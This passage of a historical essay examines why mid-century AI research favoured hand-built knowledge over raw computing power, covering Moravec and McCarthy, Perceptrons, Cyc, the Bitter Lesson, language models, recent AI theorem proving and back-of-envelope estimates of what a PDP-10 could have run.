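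After the report, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale, and the next major effort came out of a meeting in September 1982, whose findings became part of the government's Alvey programme. That part was called "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", so the renewed funding was tied to the knowledge-based approach.

There is no good evidence that Edinburgh's request for a PDP-10 caused its loss of funding. Lighthill's main objections concerned the combinatorial explosion and the lack of a coherent subject between automation and the study of the brain, and he did not criticise the field for wanting the machine. The cost may still have made the Council look harder at Edinburgh. Because the request came before the loss of funding, one could read the episode as a warning to anyone who told a sponsor that AI needed bigger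 computers.

### The business of expert systems

In the early 1980s companies began to pay for AI in the form of expert systems. Peter Hart, who had worked on Shakey, moved into expert systems when ARPA's money for robots ran out and later helped found a company. He recalled in Haigh's Communications of the ACM article that a new expert-system company seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three of them. He warned that Japan's Fifth Generation project threatened American industry and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

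The expert systems business had no reason to dwell on a shortage of raw computing power. Customers could only buy programs that ran on machines they could afford, so a method that needed a million PDP-10s had no market. Companies complained mostly about staff costs, and anyone in the industry could see that knowledge was expensive and hard to maintain. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

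Feigenbaum's companies also gave him a financial interest in the doctrine he taught. That is no reason to reject the doctrine, since he had argued for it long before it was profitable and had Dendral and Mycin as evidence. Commercial success did give it publicity and jobs that the argument for hardware lacked.

The boom did produce some new hardware. Researchers at MIT had designed computers with special processors for running Lisp, and two companies grew out of this work. A Lisp machine served one person and ran AI programs efficiently, so its designers clearly thought speed mattered. But they wanted to make existing kinds of program faster and more pleasant to write, a much smaller ambition than Moravec's. The machines were very expensive, and ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, soon destroyed the market for them.

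### Did researchers keep quiet to protect their funding?

In the 1976 memo, Moravec wrote that many people in AI's early days had suspected that their machines were much too small, but had hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. When results remained sparse, he said, the field avoided the subject. He gave three reasons: wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done, and the fear that raising the problem "could cause AI to be considered impractical", which would reduce its funding.

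AI researchers had a financial motive to discount raw computing power. They depended on a few sponsors, and they had already seen American funding for machine translation dry up after a critical government report in 1966. Haigh writes that the field's health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. At the long-run rate of tenfold every five years, a millionfold improvement in hardware takes 30 years. A DARPA manager in 1975, who had to justify each project by its military usefulness, could hardly have welcomed a proposal that began with that calculation. Moravec recalled that people found his estimate "horribly pessimistic".

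A motive does not show that anyone acted on it, and Moravec named nobody who had kept quiet and described no conversation about it. McCarthy is the only colleague whose private opinion survives, and it does not fit the charge. He wrote his comments on the memo for a student in his own laboratory, where he had no sponsor to impress, and he still doubted that existing machines were the problem. He repeated this view for another three decades, long after the funding crisis of the 1970s, so he seems to have believed it.

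Researchers also told their sponsors quite often about shortages of computing power. The clearest case is from 1971, when the speech group told ARPA to plan for a computer hundreds of times as fast as a KA10, and got its programme. By 1983 DARPA was promising faster computers as part of its case to Congress for Strategic Computing. AI researchers also served on a NASA study group, chaired by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that urged the agency to improve its computing.

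MIT's proposal to ARPA for 1970–71 is more ambiguous. None of its seven headings for planned work concerns equipment, and hardware comes up mainly as a theoretical topic, such as the trade-off between memory and computing time. But Minsky and Papert did tell ARPA that the cost of computing limited one of their main projects, a programming language called PLANNER. PLANNER was to have "demons", procedures that lie dormant until a certain kind of event occurs and then act on it. In a chess program, for example, a demon could intercept any proposed king move and check whether the right to castle still mattered.

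A program with many demons has to keep checking whether any of their conditions have come true. Minsky and Papert wrote that this would take far too much computation in an ordinary language, but they thought PLANNER could do it at "a large but not impossible cost". Because the machine was too slow for the full language to be practical, four of their colleagues wrote a smaller version, MICRO-PLANNER, in which demons could respond efficiently only to simple patterns of symbols. Minsky and Papert reported this openly, but they treated it as a problem to be solved with better compilers and did not ask how much faster a computer would have to be to run the full version.

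These requests all asked for a better machine for a particular purpose, or for a speed-up of perhaps a few hundred times. Nobody in these examples told a sponsor that the general goal of AI was out of reach by a factor of a million. Moravec could still be right that researchers kept quiet about this out of fear, but his charge is hard to test, because a researcher who disagreed with him would have left the same record. His second reason, that people felt nothing could be done, does not depend on concealment. A laboratory could not make the semiconductor industry move faster, so its members may have preferred to work on things they could change.

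### Where each side published

The case for knowledge appeared where AI researchers would read it. Newell and Simon made it in their Turing Award lecture, and Newell made it in his presidential address. Feigenbaum presented his 1977 paper as an invited speaker at the international AI conference, and ten years later he and Lenat presented the knowledge principle at the same conference. Moravec's case for computing power circulated as a laboratory memo and then appeared in Analog, a science-fiction magazine.

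Moravec's own account of how his predictions developed mentions no rejected paper, so it doesn't show that the field shut him out. The form of the memo is part of the explanation. It has sections called "Harangue" and "Bombast", and its acknowledgements thank McCarthy along with the PDP-10 and HAL-9000, the computer in the film *2001*. It also speculates about battles of wits between sperm whales and giant squid, an idea McCarthy called "far out". The Analog version also describes circuits built from magnetic monopoles, particles that may not exist, and predicts that machine intelligence may replace evolution by DNA. A conference referee could reasonably have asked for a narrower paper.

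Still, the choice of venue mattered, because a conference paper on the computing needs of vision would have invited a published reply with someone else's estimate. McCarthy wrote a reply, but he left it in a file on the Stanford computer, where few people were likely to read it.

Textbooks and courses then passed on the prevailing view. The Association for Computing Machinery's 1978 model curriculum recommended an AI course on knowledge representation, search and system architecture. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich called the need for knowledge one of the few hard and fast results of AI's first 20 years. Students in such a course would learn to represent facts and prune search trees, but could easily finish it without encountering the question of how much computing a brain does.

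In his review of the Lighthill report, McCarthy wrote that much AI work had the "look ma, no hands" disease. Somebody gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and announces it in a paper, without coherently explaining how the program works. His example was a newsletter that printed the scores of games between chess programs as if the players were people. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, and how a later program might recognise that kind of position.

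McCarthy's demand was sensible, and Moravec's remarks on chess would have been more convincing if they had met it. But by that standard a researcher got little credit for showing that an old program did much better on a machine 100 times as fast, because the result contained no new mechanism. Such experiments were needed to settle the dispute about hardware. McCarthy didn't say that such papers were worthless, and no count of rejected papers exists to show how editors would have treated them. One can infer only that an ambitious student had better reasons to invent a mechanism than to measure the effect of speed.

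McCarthy's review lists a second disease, working only on theories that mathematicians can already handle. One of his examples was statistical decision theory, which he thought had little relevance to AI. He complained that it had led people to treat perception as sorting signals into classes, when the task was to describe what is there. IBM's speech group was building its recogniser on statistics at about the same time, but mostly outside the AI community, so AI researchers who shared McCarthy's view had little reason to follow the work.

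### Neural networks and *Perceptrons*

Neural networks were another method that could use a great deal of computing, but symbolic researchers had largely stopped taking them seriously by the 1970s. People often attribute this to Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. It analysed networks with only one layer of adjustable connections, a simple kind that Frank Rosenblatt had made famous.

The best-known limitation of such a network concerns a very easy task, telling whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. The network multiplies the inputs by two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. To get all four cases right, it must satisfy these conditions:

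1. Inputs 0 and 0 are the same, so the total, 0, must not exceed *t*.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 are different, so *w*₁ must be greater than *t*.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 are different, so *w*₂ must be greater than *t*.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 are the same, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must not exceed *t*.

The second and third conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*. The first requires *t* to be at least 0, so 2*t* is at least *t*. The sum is therefore greater than *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights works, so more training or computing speed cannot help. A network with a second layer can do the task.

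Many people took Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as proof that the whole neural network approach had failed. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the book's proofs did not force this conclusion. In his view, it became the official one because symbolic AI was establishing itself as an institution, with its own authorities and way of distributing resources. He pointed out that people rewrote the official history of the debate when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

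In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" in the energy behind the research, and said that he and Minsky had thought misleading attempts to put networks to practical use were wasting money and effort. But he denied that they had set out to kill the field, and wrote that more than half the book described surprising things these networks could do. He blamed the book's reception on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism to explain all intelligence, which led them to judge every mechanism as simply good or bad. He thought funding had encouraged this habit, since sponsors would pay more readily for a result that promised to apply everywhere.

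Papert had an obvious interest in a milder version of events, but he and Olazaran agree on the main point, that the field concluded more from the book than the book had proved. Papert's admission about funding also makes his account easier to believe. The citation study by the sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières fits too, since it found that symbolic work had far more influence than work on networks for most of this period. Citations can show how one-sided the field was, but not whether institutions, disappointing results or slow computers made it so.

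*Perceptrons* was also, in part, a study of how much computing a task needs, a question Newell left off his list. Papert said that he and Minsky wanted to know why a network could do some tasks easily while others took enormous numbers of repetitions or huge amounts of machinery. For example, a small network can tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is in one piece or several. Most readers took this work as a verdict on neural networks, though they could have taken it as the start of a theory of computing requirements.

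Slow machines may have contributed to that verdict, but they can't explain all of it. Papert described a later experiment in which a two-layer network learned to tell whether its inputs were different after 2,232 repetitions, which he found laborious. Even at 1,000 instructions per repetition, a KA10 with no other users would have finished in about six seconds, so in this case researchers of the 1960s had needed a good way to train the second layer more than a faster computer. Speed did limit work on larger networks. Training a network with 100,000 connections for a million repetitions, at ten instructions per connection, takes a trillion instructions. A researcher with a tenth of a KA10's time would have waited ten months for the result.

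## How the arguments fared once computing became cheap

By 2000, a $2,500 personal computer was about as fast as 2,750 PDP-10s on Nordhaus's index. Researchers could run experiments that the laboratories of the 1970s could only argue about. The results help settle which doctrines were true, but not what people should have believed in 1980, before anyone had those results.

### Cyc

From 1984 until his death in 2023, Douglas Lenat worked on Cyc, his attempt to write down common sense by hand. Cyc was the most thorough test of the belief that people could supply a program with the knowledge it needs.

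Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explained that the staff found things to write down by taking pieces of text at random and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were replaced with "roof", it would refer to the barn. The staff therefore recorded that horses have heads, and that barns have roofs but no heads. They made each rule as general as they could ("animals have heads"), added related ones, such as that two horses never share a head, and then wrote them all in formal logic.

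Cyc can chain such rules. Given that a woman has just seen her daughter take a first step, it can infer that the woman is smiling. Daughters are children, people love their children, and a first step is an important achievement. People are happy when someone they love achieves something important, and happy people smile. Each rule has exceptions, so the conclusion is only likely, but Cyc can print every step that led to it.

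Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated the size of the job in 1987. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives the outcome.

| | Estimate in 1987 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 1 million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Time | About a decade | Four decades |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |

The sizes are hard to compare, because one frame can hold many assertions. The labour was ten times the estimate. Lenat had thought that once Cyc held enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and eventually by running its own experiments. Around 1990 he expected this to start by 1995. In 2016 he described the project as essentially done, but Cyc was still not learning by itself. His company, Cycorp, sold it for more ordinary work, such as a database of terrorist groups and a system that let doctors at the Cleveland Clinic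 search patient records in English.

Outsiders have found it hard to judge how good Cyc is at common sense. In 2015 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who sympathised with the approach, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's ideas may have failed to spread because the system was closed. In *Logic, Math and AI*, Wolfram called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic.

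In 1995 Lenat asked how far anyone would get with something simpler that lacked everyday knowledge. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) says that researchers have not conclusively settled the question, but it notes great progress on many of the jobs he had intended for Cyc, including translation, spelling correction and understanding speech. Others made most of that progress without a hand-built store of common sense. This is stronger evidence against the hand-coding programme than Cyc's disappointing record, since a single project can fail because of its management or secrecy.

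### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known general assessment of hand-built knowledge in AI is *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had been the most effective "by a large margin". He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. He wrote that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run this approach stops making progress and a method that uses more computation overtakes it.

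Rich Sutton's examples of computing power winning out over built-in human knowledge were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search with special hardware. Newell and Simon had warned in 1975 against counting on brute force to make up for missing knowledge, and on chess they were largely wrong. But Deep Blue's builders had also given it libraries of openings and endgames and carefully tuned its evaluation of positions.

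The evidence from Go is clearer. DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo partly on games between human experts. A later program, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself, and it was stronger. Removing the human examples did no harm in the end, although games suit this kind of learning unusually well because a program can play millions of them, each with a clear result.

Sutton's account of speech recognition is less reliable. He described the ARPA competition of the 1970s as a victory for statistical methods that did far more computation, but the winner, Harpy, relied on a hand-written grammar and did less computing than Hearsay-II. His lesson fits IBM's later work much better. His vision example has a weakness too, because modern networks still build in a very useful piece of human knowledge about images. As he conceded, they use convolution, which means looking for the same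 small patterns in every part of an image.

Sutton also explained why hand-built knowledge was so attractive. He wrote that most researchers had worked "as if the computation available to the agent were constant", which would make human knowledge one of the only ways to improve. Computation was nearly constant in the AI laboratories of the 1970s and 1980s. Someone who expected to have about 1 MIPS for the next ten years had good reason to spend those years writing rules, even though a method that needed a much faster machine would eventually outperform the rules.

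### Two readings of language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. One can read the success of these models as a decisive defeat for Lenat and Feigenbaum, or as confirmation of their knowledge principle, the claim that a program performs well mainly because of the knowledge it contains.

The case that the knowledge-based arguments were defeated is simple. Nobody wrote the model's facts down in logic, one at a time. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum dismissed the hopes that a learning program could start from scratch and that a neural network would succeed if it were big enough. Both hopes were much better founded than they thought. In a 2025 interview, Sutton said of the old controversy between general methods and human knowledge that "the weak methods have just totally won", using Newell and Simon's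 term for methods that do without specialist knowledge.

Yet in the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton hesitated to count language models as support for his view. He said they were clearly a way of using massive computation but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he thought would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He also refused to treat the lesson as a law, calling it an observation about one period of history that might not hold for the next 70 years. Patel disagreed with him about where to start, and *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) argues that learning by imitating human text complements learning from rewards.

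An experiment by Patel and a colleague supports the reading in favour of knowledge. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports that they took one published model-building recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They then measured how much computing each combination needed to reach a given score on a set of easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At their largest scale, improvements in text between 2019 and 2025 reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

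Much as Feigenbaum would have predicted, the model's training text mattered more than its design. However, Patel and his colleague thought that larger models may benefit less from carefully chosen text, because they have the capacity for poorer text too. They also thought that the main value of better recipes was to make more computing usable, which their measure does not capture.

Both readings are partly right, because the doctrine of the 1980s combined several claims. The knowledge principle does not specify how a program gets its knowledge, and language models are consistent with it. Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong to add that people would have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand. It was also a mistake to infer from the importance of knowledge that hardware matters little. Training a typical notable model of 2023 took about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which would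 have taken a KA10 about a billion years at one operation per instruction. The leading models required more operations.

Lenat and Marcus objected that such models don't represent their knowledge explicitly, so nobody can check where a belief came from or correct it directly. They proposed combining the models with a system like Cyc. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They reported that ChatGPT could say that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet* but not whether he dies during the play, and later models answer such questions easily. The difficulty of checking and correcting beliefs doesn't depend on such mistakes, so it is a reason to want explicit knowledge even in a program that performs well without it.

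From about 1978, IBM's speech group estimated the probability of the next word from counts of three-word sequences. This worked better than many linguists expected, and large language models are now trained on a larger version of the same task. But nothing in those counts suggested that a program trained to predict the next word could one day answer questions or write software. Sutton, who had always hoped that general methods would win, told Patel that he was surprised by how well neural networks handled language.

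Moravec was right that AI needed far more computing power, but he too failed to foresee that people would first use it to have machines learn from written text. In *Ripples and Puddles* he compared three routes to machine intelligence: reasoning programs, simulations of nervous systems, and robots that gradually learn to perceive and move. He expected the robots to contribute most.

### Theorem proving after Lighthill

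Lighthill used theorem proving to show that the combinatorial explosion cancels the benefit of faster machines. Later experience supports this claim for programs that search without much guidance, and some of the best evidence comes from Cyc.

Cyc contained a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any question expressed in its logic. The system used it only when everything else had failed. Lenat eventually noticed that more than a million of these calls in a row had run out of time, and that this had been happening for decades. In about 2013 he quietly switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. At the long-run rate of tenfold every five years, computing had by then become about 600,000 times cheaper since the project began, close to the millionfold gap that Moravec estimated. The general prover still ran out of time, although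 Cyc's store of rules had also grown, which made the search harder.

Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A general prover would follow a chain from the city to the state, the country, the planet and so on. The specialised reasoner works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff showed its reasoning to experts, asked how they avoided those steps, and often wrote another specialised reasoner based on the answer.

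AI systems nevertheless prove difficult theorems now. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI proved that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow discussed the proof in Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* sets out a Claude model's method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both results belong to complexity theory, the field that supplied the mathematics of combinatorial explosion.

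Blind search could not have found these proofs. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and at each step the program has 100 moves to choose from, only one of which is right. After a wrong move, it starts again. The table shows how many attempts it needs on average, and how much longer a proof it could find in the same time on a machine a million times faster.

| Chance of choosing the right step | Average attempts for 200 steps | Extra steps on a machine a million times faster |
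|---|---|---|
| 1% (blind guessing) | 10⁴⁰⁰ | 3 |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 20 |
| 90% | 1.4 billion | 131 |
| 99% | 7 | 1,375 |

Real programs waste less, because they can go back one step instead of starting again and because most theorems have more than one proof. But a faster machine is still almost useless with poor guidance and extremely valuable with good guidance.

Training enables a language model to propose steps that are likely to be useful, much as a mathematician does. Developers train it on a great deal of mathematics and on problems whose answers a computer can check. McCarthy, Newell and Simon were right that a program has to avoid most of the search, but they expected people to supply the means of avoiding it. In 1973 Stuart Sutherland conceded that there was no solution in sight for making programs create their own heuristics. Training on a huge scale turned out to be a solution.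 Faster machines helped theorem proving enormously, mainly by making it possible for programs to learn what to search.

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's draughts program improved its evaluation of positions by playing. Researchers in the 1970s therefore knew that a program could learn some of its guidance, but their evidence came from a narrow example. Even now, one should be careful about generalising from mathematics. Sutton told Patel that mathematics resembles planning, because a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation alone. Learning how the physical world behaves also requires observing it.

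### A digit reader on a PDP-10

McCarthy believed that the machines of the 1970s were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. One way to test this is to calculate how later ideas would have run on a PDP-10.

Backpropagation is a good candidate. It trains networks with several layers, which the methods behind the simple networks in *Perceptrons* could not do. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. The procedure is short:

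1. Feed an example through the network and compare the output with the right answer.
2. Work backwards from the output, layer by layer, calculating how a small change in each connection would affect the error.
3. Adjust every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Go on to the next example.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 adjustable values and was trained on 7,291 small images. Training took 23 passes through the images and lasted three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The network misread 102 of about 2,000 new digits.

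The Sun-4/260 ran at about 10 MIPS, so it executed about 2.6 trillion instructions in three days of training. A KA10 with no other users would have needed 79 days, and a KL10 about 17. Memory would have been tight but sufficient. At four bits per pixel, all the training images would have filled about 207,000 of the 262,144 words that a program could address. The finished network uses about 64,000 multiplications to read a digit, so at ten instructions each, a KA10 could have read one in under two seconds.

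So McCarthy was right about this task. A PDP-10 could have learned to read digits in the 1970s if somebody had known what program to write. The mathematics was also available, since Paul Werbos had described in his 1974 thesis how to apply the method to networks.

But the calculation assumes that the designers already know which network to build and how to train it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, repeated LeCun's experiment in 2022. The original images were lost, so he used similar ones from a larger collection. His laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds. He then added ideas from the intervening 33 years one by one, and also tested the effect of more data. The last column gives the time each run would have taken on LeCun's workstation, assuming that time is proportional to the number of images processed.

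| Version | Digits misread, out of 2,007 | Time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 82 | 3 days |
| Newer measure of error | 87 | 3 days |
| Newer training algorithm | 72 | 3 days |
| Shifted copies of the images | 43 | 8 days |
| Random switching-off of units, with simpler units | 32 | 10 days |
| Original method with 50,000 images | 54 | 89 days |
| All the changes with 50,000 images | 24 | Not reported |

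The later ideas cut the errors by about 60 percent without enlarging the network, which supports McCarthy's position. Training on more data also helped, but that run would have taken more than six years on a KA10. The table lists only the versions that Karpathy chose to report. If finding them took 40 of the shortest runs, his laptop would have needed an hour, LeCun's workstation four months and a KA10 nearly nine years. Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would soon have been unable to improve the system further without a bigger computer.

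The gap between the computing needed to use a method and the computing needed to discover it widens as the task gets harder. AlexNet, the network that convinced many vision researchers in 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It needs about 700 million multiplications per picture, so a KL10 could have labelled one in roughly an hour. McCarthy had challenged Moravec to show a computer seeing by brute force by running overnight on a single picture, and AlexNet would have passed that test on McCarthy's own machine. Training AlexNet took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, which would have taken the KL10 about 40,000 years at ten instructions per multiplication.

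### Why good methods can look bad on small machines

Recent work on language models suggests that some of the most important ideas bring little benefit until a researcher has a great deal of computing power. Slow machines therefore posed a more serious problem than the delay in research that the digit reader might suggest.

Earlier estimates suggested that better algorithms cut the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of this gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much more computing it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates for those they didn't test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

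Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by comparing designs at different scales. They tested the transformer, the design behind today's language models, against the LSTM, an older network that reads a text one piece at a time. To reach a level of performance that took a transformer about 10¹⁵ operations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. They extended the trend to the amount of computing typically used to train a notable model in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early form of transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. They attributed 88 percent of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and a better rule for dividing computing between a model's size and its training text.

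A machine running at 1 MIPS takes 32 years to execute 10¹⁵ instructions. A researcher in the 1980s would therefore have needed an entire career to reach the scale at which the newer design had an eightfold advantage, and would never have come near the scale at which the advantage was a factor of hundreds. In an experiment small enough for her machine, the advantage might have been too slight to notice.

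Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. Karpathy found a similar result when he shrank an image transformer to about the size of LeCun's network and could not get it to perform as well as the older design. Someone who had invented the transformer in 1989 and tested it fairly would have had good reason to abandon it.

This argument is stronger than the one Moravec made from his robot. He knew which changes he wanted to try and lacked only the time to run them. But if the best ideas look mediocre on a small machine, researchers who run the experiment will reach the wrong conclusion, and comparing methods more carefully will make them more confident of it. This also helps explain why so many people in the 1970s lost faith in general methods, since their experiments were honest and the general methods were disappointing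 on machines of that size.

The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, because the largest network that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million adjustable values. The factor depends heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, and better tuning of the LSTM might reduce it. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about the reasoning programs of the 1970s. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain, but adds that better data may have produced most of the progress in software.

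There is also a different explanation of the main finding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, and illustrates this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing. If *T* is 1,000, the same improvement multiplies capability by 100. But the paper points out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers precisely because they had large computers. Had computing stayed scarce, they might have put the same effort into programs for small machines and found much better ones.

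If that is right, the weakness of transformers at small scale is weak evidence of what a PDP-10 could have done with the best possible program. McCarthy's belief could then still be true, at least for reasoning, which unlike vision doesn't have to keep up with a stream of pixels. Nobody knows the minimum computing power that intelligence requires, because few people have had any reason, since 1-MIPS machines became obsolete, to spend years looking for the most intelligent program that would run on one.
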